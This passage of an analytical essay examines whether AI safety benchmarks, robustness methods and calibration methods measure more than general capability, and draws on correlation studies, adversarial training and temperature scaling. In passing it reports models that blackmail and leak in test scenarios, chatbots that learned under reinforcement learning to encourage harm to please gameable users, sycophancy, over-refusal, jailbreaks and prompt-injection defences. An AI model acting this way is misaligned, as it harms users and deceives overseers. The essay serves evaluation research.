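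Scores can correlate differently with general capabilities because they measure different things. Telling unsafe records from harmless ones depends largely on a model's ability, but how readily it calls records unsafe need not. That readiness heavily affects specificity, the share of harmless records called harmless. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo are about equally weak on GPQA, but Llama's specificity was only 4%, while Mistral-Nemo's was 80%. Llama also caught practically every unsafe record, because it called nearly everything unsafe. Recall, the share of unsafe records caught, has a correlation with MMLU of only 0.40, compared with 0.71 for balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. This is probably because a model that calls too many records unsafe gains in recall what it loses in specificity, so balanced accuracy mostly measures the ability to tell the records apart.

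F1 also rewards answering "unsafe" every time. Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe, so a program that does this has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results had a lower F1, although all five could to some extent tell unsafe records from harmless ones. The model with the highest specificity, o3-mini at 0.97, had an F1 only 0.012 above the program's. But specificity is no more reliable when used alone, since a program that always answers "harmless" would get a perfect score. Specificity's low correlation with MMLU does not make it a better measure of safety than F1.

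### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

The audit of agent benchmarks is small. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely outscored the typical model, and four on which the ranking seemed to depend on whether models followed the required answer format. They then grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or privacy, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

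Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. In one of the two privacy tests, models are asked for people's email addresses, and a model that has memorised more of its training data can presumably reveal more of them. The unsafe-behaviour group contains WMDP and a sycophancy test, so its result agrees with the 2024 findings.

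Across all four concepts, however, the average absolute correlation with capability benchmarks was only 0.04 higher than the average with other safety concepts.

Desai and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers that they had set aside. For each pair of benchmarks, they used either one ability score per model for both benchmarks or a separate score for each. They measured the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Separate scores raised AUC by an average of 0.012 when one benchmark was about ethics and the other about a capability, which is no more than for two capability benchmarks. The gain was much larger, 0.062, when a refusal benchmark was paired with an over-refusal benchmark. Refusal benchmarks test whether models turn down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether they wrongly turn down harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended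 to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Grant-funded work that raises refusal scores may therefore have simply made a model more cautious.

#### Score format

The way researchers score a benchmark can affect its correlations with other benchmarks as much as its subject does. Desai and colleagues examined what predicted a high correlation between pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a format (multiple choice, free text matched against a reference answer, or free text graded by a language model) had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between grading by a language model and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept had no positive effect.

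These coefficients probably overstate the effect of format. Language models graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so benchmarks that differ in format mostly also differ in what they measure. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, did group with other multiple-choice tests, but it is only one case. Still, if a multiple-choice safety test correlates with a capability score built mostly from multiple-choice tests, some of the correlation may come from the shared format.

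#### Relabelling BBQ

Desai and colleagues also tested whether particular benchmarks belong under another label. They took a benchmark's average correlation with tests of a rival concept, ignoring sign, and subtracted its average correlation with tests of its own concept. A positive result favours the rival label.

For accuracy on BBQ, the bias test with ambiguous and disambiguated questions, the difference between reasoning and bias was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. By this measure, BBQ accuracy is closer to a reasoning test than to other bias tests. Desai and colleagues point out that a model can get an ambiguous question wrong through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. Their accuracy score also averages the two kinds of question, and the disambiguated questions may account for much of the result, since Ren and colleagues had found that they correlate closely with capability.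 The finding matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the set that the developers reported when they released GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The test does not relabel every benchmark. OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, stayed clearly closer to its own concept than to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. A new label also doesn't necessarily imply safetywashing. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts whether a person with a given age, sex, race and education earns more than $50,000, and its score falls if its predictions differ between groups. The benchmark was closer to knowledge than to bias, but its correlation with knowledge was negative, perhaps because models with more knowledge have learned more about existing inequality. As with WMDP, developers cannot raise this score by building a more knowledgeable model.

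#### Older and newer models

To check whether the results depended on old, weak models, Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Eight of the nine main findings held in both groups. The BBQ result was 0.12 for the older models and 0.18 for the newer ones, and format's lead over concept grew from 0.43 to 0.84. The OR-Bench result kept its direction, but with half as many models its interval included zero.

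That is reassuring about the general pattern, including the tendency of some safety concepts to correlate with capability. But the comparison uses averages over groups of benchmarks, so it doesn't show that any single correlation from 2024 still holds. It is also weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, because the newer group is mostly small and mid-sized models, with a few stronger ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

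### Confounding by developers' safety work

A correlation can be accurate and still mislead if a third factor affects both variables. In a comment on the post by adamk and colleagues, shash42 suggested that more capable models may be safer because they tend to come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on, and not because they are more capable. shash42 concluded that the correlations reflect how AI has developed more than they reflect the benchmarks. Anyone who wanted a benchmark to look less dependent on capability could also choose models that lower the correlation.

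This comment led adamk, one of the paper's authors, to concede that the correlations are not causal. In the same reply, adamk added that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. An earlier draft had put more weight on "model classes", meaning models made with the same mix of techniques, and adamk thought the method makes most sense within one class or even one family.

Comparing models across developers can mislead. Suppose one developer's three models have capability ranks of 1, 2 and 3 and safety ranks of 3, 2 and 1. A second developer, with better models and a larger safety team, has capability ranks of 4, 5 and 6 and safety ranks of 6, 5 and 4. Within each company, the more capable model is always less safe. Across all six models, the squared rank differences sum to 16, so the rank correlation is 1 − 96/210 = +0.54. An analyst who looked only at this pooled figure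 would conclude that safety improves with capability, but the positive correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two companies.

Real data show something similar. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between capability and safety for each of six developers, using the blackmail and leaking scenarios and a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers).

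| Developer | Jailbreaks | Blackmail and leaking | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |

Models of similar capability also differed widely in how safely they behaved. In the blackmail and leaking scenarios, o3-mini behaved safely 99% of the time, Grok 4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%. Similarly, in *PropensityBench*, Claude 4 Sonnet was less inclined towards unsafe actions than most of the models that users rated above it. These gaps fit the idea that developers' choices matter a great deal, although Wang and colleagues warn that MMLU and GPQA may miss skills that matter for agents.

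Comparing models within a family, as adamk suggests, removes much of the confounding but makes the sampling problem far worse. If four models fall in random order on two tests, there is a one in twelve chance that the two rankings will be identical or exactly reversed. Mistral's correlation of −1.00 is therefore weak evidence.

Regression is another way to separate the factors. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that newer models committed fewer safety violations, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate across 72 models. For the open-weight models, it then estimates the effects of size and release date together, with a separate baseline for each model family. Larger models and newer models both had fewer violations, and the two effects were similar in magnitude. Size therefore doesn't fully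 explain the differences in violation rate, but release date is a crude stand-in for safety work, because a newer model is usually more capable than an older one of the same size.

The 2024 paper partly answers the objection. Developers do much of their safety work during chat training, which base models have not had. If that work explained the high correlations, they should mostly disappear among base models, but for TruthfulQA, ETHICS and QuALITY they stayed at about 70% or more. Capability is therefore the more likely explanation for these three benchmarks. The correlation with training compute does not help answer the objection, because a developer that can afford more compute can usually afford more safety research.

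Confounding can also hide a relationship. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 1,000 questions from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and it refused 666 of them. They counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so the developer's training to refuse made a capable model appear to lack hazardous knowledge and therefore to be safe.

### Whether a low correlation is a good sign

Ren and colleagues advise researchers to design safety benchmarks with low capability correlations. But a low correlation can also come from noise. A benchmark that scored models at random would have an expected correlation of zero with capability.

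Less extreme noise also weakens the observed correlation, but by less. If the capability score is nearly free of noise, the observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the safety test's reliability, which measures how consistently the test ranks models. Wang and colleagues compared the two halves of their blackmail and leaking test and estimated its reliability at only 0.70. At that level, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as about 0.50. Their tests with many separate questions had reliabilities of 0.96 or above.

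Readers often lack the information to make this adjustment. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. They also argue that these rates are a poor measure of actual harm. For example, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm that toxic text causes.

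#### Predicting harmful behaviour after training

If the benchmarks with low correlations capture something important about safety, they should help predict which models behave badly later. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested this on 11 of the chat models from the 2024 analysis, using Ren and colleagues' benchmark scores.

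They trained each model further by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they earn a high reward. The reward came from a language model that simulated the user's satisfaction. Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they would like answers that harmed them in the long run. In the first of three settings, Therapy Talk, a life-coach chatbot talked with users about problems such as substance abuse. In the second, Action Advice, a general chatbot advised users who were considering a harmful habit for the first time, and in the third it answered political questions. A separate language model rated how far each answer encouraged the harmful behaviour or, in the political setting, echoed the user's ideology. Each model's outcome was the largest gap during training between its ratings with gameable users and its ratings with the others.

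Higher scores on these benchmarks are meant to indicate safer models, so a useful benchmark should correlate negatively with harm. Five of the seven benchmarks, including MACHIAVELLI, CrowS-Pairs and resistance to jailbreaks, had correlations between −0.28 and +0.44, none statistically significant. Discrim-Eval's correlation was significant in two settings, but it was −0.64 in Therapy Talk and +0.65 on political questions, where higher scores went with more harm.

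Sycophancy was the exception. In Action Advice, models with better sycophancy scores became much less harmful (correlation −0.87). Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that both the benchmark and this setting depend on whether a model detects what the user wants to hear. The correlation was −0.57 on political questions, which was not significant, and +0.31 in Therapy Talk.

This exception adds little support for decorrelated benchmarks, because sycophancy scores were not really independent of capability. They fell as capability rose in the 2024 data. The capability score predicted the outcome in Action Advice slightly better than the sycophancy score did (+0.90), and more capable models became more harmful. In Therapy Talk, more capable models became less harmful (−0.63).

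The failure of the other benchmarks is also weak evidence against them. With 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 in either direction to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also made 21 comparisons between benchmarks and this outcome, and one would be expected to look significant by chance. All the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the users were simulated. CrowS-Pairs tests for stereotypes and was not designed to predict whether a chatbot would encourage somebody to smoke, so a grant to reduce stereotyping could succeed completely without affecting that outcome.

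A safety benchmark has better support if its results agree with a different test of the same property after adjusting for capability. Wang and colleagues found one such case. After they adjusted for MMLU and GPQA, models that completed fewer harmful tasks on AgentHarm also resisted jailbreaks better, with a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled by developer. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour, which a low correlation with capability could not do.

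## Robustness research that raised general performance, and research that did not

Robustness researchers have been running fixed-model tests for years, so an analyst can compare what the capability correlations suggest with what the methods did. Hendrycks and Mazeika define the field broadly, as research that helps AI systems withstand adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events. The results for unusual situations differ greatly from those for adversaries.

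### Natural shifts and deliberate attacks

A natural shift is a change in the data that nobody intended to fool the model. For example, a photo classifier may be given pictures with backgrounds unlike those in its training set, or a tissue-slide classifier may be given slides that another hospital stained differently. In a deliberate attack, someone alters an input to make the model err or break its rules. Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example, and the change is often too small for a person to notice.

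Ren and colleagues tested both. For image models, their capability score is simply accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test | What the model faces | Capability correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong | 97.9% | – |
| ANLI | Questions of logical inference that fooled earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and other alterations | 65.5% | 69.2% |
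| AdvGLUE++ | Similar tasks with stronger alterations | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Gradient attacks on ImageNet | Photographs with small changes calculated to mislead the model | −41.8% | – |
| Jailbreaks, written by people | Prompts meant to get around a model's refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks, written by a language model | The same | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Jailbreaks, found by automated search | The same | −28.4% | −9.2% |

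ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs that Hendrycks, Basart and others called "natural adversarial examples". They collected labelled photographs from the web and kept those that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, got wrong. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) showed that models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The pictures were hard for one generation of classifiers, but better classifiers soon scored much higher. The same happened with SWAG, a language test that its creators had filtered in a similar way. The best model scored 59% when the test appeared, and two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%, about level with a human expert.

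AdvGLUE correlates highly with general capabilities even though its text is deliberately altered. The alterations were designed to fool BERT and a closely related model, so for a newer model they mostly amount to slightly messy text. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 61.7% for the same tasks without alterations, so the attacks barely distinguish AdvGLUE from an ordinary language test.

They suggest that fixed test sets are more open to safetywashing than attacks that adapt to each model. That fits the image results, but the jailbreak prompts were also fixed in advance, since they had been developed against other models. A simpler explanation is that jailbreak tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which depends heavily on how its developer trained it, whereas ANLI and AdvGLUE measure whether it answers correctly.

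The jailbreak correlations are better read as low than as negative. By the formula in the previous section, the 95% intervals for two of the three include zero, and the interval for the strongest runs from −0.71 to −0.03. The correlation for gradient attacks comes from 63 image models and has an interval of about −0.61 to −0.18. But developers had trained all 63 to resist attacks, so the correlation may partly reflect how much accuracy each developer gave up for robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), an earlier comparison without this problem, examined 18 leading ImageNet classifiers and also found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool.

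### Why training against attacks can lower accuracy

The usual defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, the researchers search for the small change that most increases the model's error, and then adjust the model to do better on the changed picture. In symbols, they choose the model's parameters θ to achieve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the change, ε the largest change allowed and L the model's error. Ordinary training leaves out δ and the inner maximum.

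*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial example to explain why this can reduce accuracy. A model must guess whether a label is +1 or −1. One feature of the input matches the label 95% of the time. Many weaker features each have the same sign as the label only slightly more than half the time.

Suppose 10,000 weak features each have an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will rely on that average. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the model wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely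 affects the strong feature, whose value is always +1 or −1, so a model that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no model can avoid this trade-off on such data. A model's accuracy under attack is at most 19 times its error rate on ordinary inputs, so a model that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

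They also found a trade-off on real pictures, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6% and raised accuracy under attack from zero to 41.9%. With a limit of 2 steps, ordinary accuracy fell only to 89.6%, and accuracy under attack rose from 1% to 69.9%.

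The theorem concerns data on which no model can be both highly accurate and robust, so it does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable for real pictures. People seem to be both fairly accurate and fairly robust, although Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks. The effect of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy also depends on the amount of data. When the researchers had few training examples, especially of handwritten digits, it improved accuracy, probably because the altered pictures served as extra training data.

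Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a setting that researchers can adjust. They split a model's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after an allowed change. The TRADES method trains the model with two goals, which are to give correct answers to unaltered pictures and to give similar answers to a picture and its altered version. The weight 1/λ sets the importance of the second goal.

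On CIFAR-10, an undefended network had an ordinary accuracy of 95.29%. TRADES with a weight of 1 reduced this to 88.64%, and accuracy under attack was 49.14%. With a weight of 6, the figures were 84.92% and 56.61%. The higher weight therefore increased error on ordinary images by 3.7 percentage points, but it cut boundary error, the share of images classified correctly until attacked, from 39.5% to 28.3%.

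TRADES lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at least 6.7 points compared with the undefended network. But with a weight of 1, it was more accurate than the leading earlier defence, which had reached 87.30% on ordinary pictures and 47.04% under attack, on both measures. A paper that reports only the improvement over an earlier defence can make a method that lowers general performance look like one that raises it. The fixed-model test must therefore use the original, undefended model as its baseline.

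### Adversarial training that improved other results

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used adversarial examples as additional training data, aiming to raise accuracy on ordinary pictures. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because adversarial and ordinary pictures have different statistical properties. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch of pictures. If a batch mixes both kinds of picture, its average and spread don't match those of either kind.

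AdvProp keeps one set of normalisation layers for ordinary pictures and another for altered ones, while the rest of the network learns from both. It discards the layers for altered pictures after training. In EfficientNet-B7, the largest standard network tested, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gains were larger on harder tests such as ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. An even larger network reached 85.5% on ImageNet, then a record for a model trained without extra data.

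Experiments with ResNets, an older family of networks, suggest that the separate layers mattered. Training on altered and ordinary pictures without separate layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. But the same training without separate layers raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 0.6 points, nearly as much as AdvProp did. Xie and colleagues attribute this gain to the larger network and to weaker attacks than earlier researchers had used. So the same technique can reduce general performance in one model and improve it in another.

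AdvProp still provided some robustness to attacks, the original purpose of adversarial training. When Taori and colleagues tested EfficientNet-B6 against a range of fairly weak attacks, its average accuracy was 34.3% with ordinary training and 50.7% with AdvProp. Robustness and general accuracy rose together, as in model C in the 2022 argument. Part of the gain came from the extra computing needed to generate new attacks throughout training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp's accuracy fell sharply when it was limited to the training budget of an ordinary model.

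The other well-known gain was in transfer learning, in which researchers reuse a network trained on one task to help with another. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on twelve other image datasets. The gain was surprising because accuracy on ImageNet usually predicts success on new tasks, and the robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet, often by a wide margin. In Taori and colleagues' tests, one robust ResNet-50 scored 57.9% on ImageNet, against 76.1% for the ordinary version.

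The robust networks matched or beat the ordinary ones. In the simplest form of transfer, researchers freeze the network and train only a small classifier on its learned features. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in a hundred classes, this gave 81.2% accuracy with a robust network and 60.1% with an ordinary one. The robust networks' average advantage was 5.2 points across all twelve datasets, but only 2.7 without CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the researchers retrained the entire network for each new task, which usually gives better results, the average advantage shrank to about 0.75 points.

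Salman and colleagues think that robustness and accuracy affect transfer separately. Among equally robust networks, the more accurate ones transferred better, as usual. Robustness seems to help independently, perhaps because a network that has learned to ignore tiny changes must rely on features closer to those people use, but they leave the full explanation open. The best level of robustness varied a lot between tasks, and they chose it separately for each one, so a developer who used a robust network without tuning that level might gain less.

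These robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet but transferred better to new tasks, so whether they count as more capable under the fixed-model test depends on which measure of general performance researchers choose. The US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US defence research agency, partly funded the work, so an analyst reviewing public grants could face this ambiguity.

### Language models in 2026

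For language models, recent results mostly show that robustness methods lower general performance. *PIPETTE* (November 2026) examines defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. It reports how many of 97 ordinary tasks two small models completed before and after training on two sets of attacks. The two forms of training were reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example responses.

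| Model and set of attacks | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 60 | 53 | 48 |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 60 | 59 | 52 |
| Llama-8B, RL-Hammer | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| Llama-8B, PISmith | 39 | 25 | 16 |

All eight trained versions completed fewer tasks than the original models. With only 97 tasks, a drop from 60 to 59 is not meaningful, but Llama-8B completed fewer than half as many tasks after supervised fine-tuning. The form of training mattered at least as much as the choice of attacks. This robustness research did not raise general performance, so anyone who discounted it for advancing capabilities would have the direction of the effect wrong.

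Better methods can reduce the loss in general performance. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces WARDEN, which gives more weight during training to the attacks that a model handles worst. In its best result, the share of successful attacks fell from 3.125% to 1.25%, while average utility rose from 80.71% to 83.21%. Utility here combines tests of knowledge and reasoning with a measure of whether the model still answers harmless requests. The baseline model had already undergone adversarial training, so, as with TRADES, the result shows that a new defence lowers performance less than an old one, not that the defended model is better than the original. Some of the gain may come from fewer needless refusals, which would make the model more useful without making it more knowledgeable.

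Other researchers also treat general performance mainly as something to protect. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes a limit on how far training pushes a model's resistance to attack, which helps the model keep its utility. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that removing such limits improved robustness. It also compares the defended models with the originals on MMLU and other standard tests, the comparison a fixed-model test needs. These papers mostly test models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the loss in general performance could be quite different in the leading models of late 2026.

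### Effective robustness

For natural shifts, a more accurate model is usually also more robust, so a higher score on a robustness test may show nothing new. Taori and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two. They begin with models that have no special robustness training and plot each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. The trend through these points gives a prediction, β, for any level of ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

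effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(ordinary accuracy)

Measuring differential progress requires this subtraction. Taori and colleagues estimated the trend to subtract by fitting it to 78 standard ImageNet classifiers, using ImageNetV2, a later set of photographs gathered in much the same way as the original.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed in *Accuracy on the Line* how regular such trends can be. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. After rescaling the accuracies so that gains near 100% counted for more, they found that a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. In further experiments with CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line. For shifts like these, general improvements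 in accuracy also improve robustness, which explains why a benchmark such as ImageNet-A can track capability so closely.

In Taori and colleagues' tests, AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's ImageNet accuracy from 84.33% with ordinary training to 85.09%, a gain of 0.76 points. It also raised the model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 from 0.32 to 0.66 points. If the trend at this level adds 1.2 points on ImageNetV2 for each point on ImageNet (an invented but plausible figure), the higher ImageNet accuracy predicts a gain of 0.91 points on ImageNetV2. AdvProp's total gain there would be 0.91 + 0.34, or 1.25 points. Only the 0.34 points that the trend does not explain, a little over a quarter of the total, would count as effective robustness.

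A difference of 0.34 points in a single comparison could easily be chance. But AdvProp also had higher effective robustness in the four next-largest versions of EfficientNet, B3 to B6, which makes a small real effect more likely. Its effective robustness was lower in B1 and B2.

How much robustness a reviewer would credit to a method also depends on which distribution shift they test. An AdvProp model had an effective robustness of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, but almost none on ImageNetV2.

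Effective robustness can also make a harmful change look good. If a method lowers accuracy a lot on ordinary data and slightly less on shifted data, the model rises above the trend while getting worse on both. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is the model's accuracy on shifted data after the method is applied minus its accuracy before. On a test of whether classifiers stay correct across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness, so ordinary models still did better on the difficult frames. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

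For some shifts, accuracy on ordinary data does not reliably predict accuracy on shifted data, so there is no trend to subtract. Miller and colleagues tested tumour-detection models on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of chance, to 95% on the new ones. A project on this problem therefore could not count on ordinary progress to solve it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled data, together with many irrelevant features, can reverse the relationship, so that models that do better on ordinary data do worse on shifted data.

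Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 with some robustness method, and found that few of these methods gave any consistent benefit on natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness had a correlation of only 0.24 with resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attacks. They warn against using this result to stop research on attacks, which are a security problem whether or not the defences help with natural shifts.

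Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. One network trained on a much larger set of ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while another trained on 300 million pictures fell 0.23 points below the trend. Effective robustness can show how much of a gain goes beyond ordinary accuracy. But collecting more data is also one of the most common ways to make a model more capable, so a project that improves effective robustness may still be general capabilities research.

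## Calibration research and its effect on general performance

Calibration research is in one respect easier to judge than robustness research, because some of its methods cannot change a model's answers. If a weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, about 80 of every 100 answers that a calibrated AI model gives with 80% confidence should be right. A calibrated model need not be a good one. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people decide when to take an umbrella.

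### Two ways to measure calibration

The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a researcher groups a model's answers by stated confidence c, and acc(c) is the share of right answers in each group. The score then splits into two terms:

Brier score = average of (acc(c) − c)² + average of acc(c) × (1 − acc(c))

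The first term is the calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which is small when the answers in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

A model that always says 90% and is right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A model that always says 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from refinement. A third model, which is right 90% of the time but always says 60%, scores 0.18, half from calibration error and half from refinement. Despite its poor calibration, it scores better than the second model, which is perfectly calibrated but less accurate.

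The root mean squared calibration error is the square root of the first term alone. Ren and colleagues reversed both metrics so that higher meant better calibrated, then compared them with accuracy on the same test, using MMLU for language models and ImageNet for 44 image models.

| Metric | Chat models | Base models | Image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Root mean squared calibration error | 20.1% | 2.5% | 15.2% |

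The models probably differed much more in accuracy than in calibration, so refinement largely determined their Brier score ranking. The results for other datasets were similar. These figures are from 2024, and the low correlations are imprecise. The formula used earlier for rank correlations gives a 95% interval for calibration error of about −0.21 to 0.55 among chat models and −0.15 to 0.43 among image models.

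Capability can affect calibration even when the correlation between them is near zero. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found consistent trends within families of image models after correcting for simple over- or underconfidence. In most families, larger models were more accurate but less well calibrated, while in one family, larger models were better on both. Pooling families with opposite trends can hide those trends, much as pooling models from different developers can create a false one.

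### Adjusting confidence without changing answers

The best-known calibration method is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues applied to image and text classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). A classifier computes a raw score for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by the same number, T, which researchers choose using data held back from training. If the scores for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1, the usual conversion gives cat a probability of 84%. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and cat's probability falls to 63%. Cat is still the most probable label, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

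On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. This metric sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The method cannot change accuracy. Guo and colleagues were aiming for safety in the everyday sense. Their examples are a car that should rely on other sensors when its pedestrian detector is unsure, and a diagnostic system that should hand doubtful cases to a doctor. The US National Science Foundation partly funded the work.

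Temperature scaling also shows why the Brier score can be fair when researchers compare methods on one model. Consider the model that is right 90% of the time but has a stated confidence of 60%. If a method raises that confidence to 90%, the model's Brier score falls from 0.18 to 0.09. The entire improvement is in calibration error, because the answers and their grouping stay the same. In practice, temperature scaling can slightly reorder answers by confidence, so refinement may change a little, but comparing methods on one model avoids the large accuracy differences that dominate comparisons across models.

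Guo and colleagues also found that ordinary progress had made calibration worse. Expected calibration error grew as they made networks deeper or wider, even where accuracy improved. Late in one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the network's probabilities declined. Waiting for more accurate networks would not have solved this problem, at least with the methods of the time.

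Other ways of adjusting confidence do affect accuracy. Binning methods, which replace a model's probabilities with frequencies observed in held-back data, tended to change the predicted labels and lower accuracy. Khalifa, Mozer and colleagues (2022), in *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling*, extended temperature scaling by giving every layer of the network a weighted vote on the answer. This consistently improved both calibration and accuracy over the original method across five architectures. So two methods called temperature scaling can produce different results on a fixed-model test.

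### Ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several copies of a network from different random starting points and averaged their predicted probabilities. They wanted better estimates of uncertainty and distinguished this aim from earlier work that used ensembles to raise accuracy. Their method also raised accuracy, reducing the error rate on ImageNet from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

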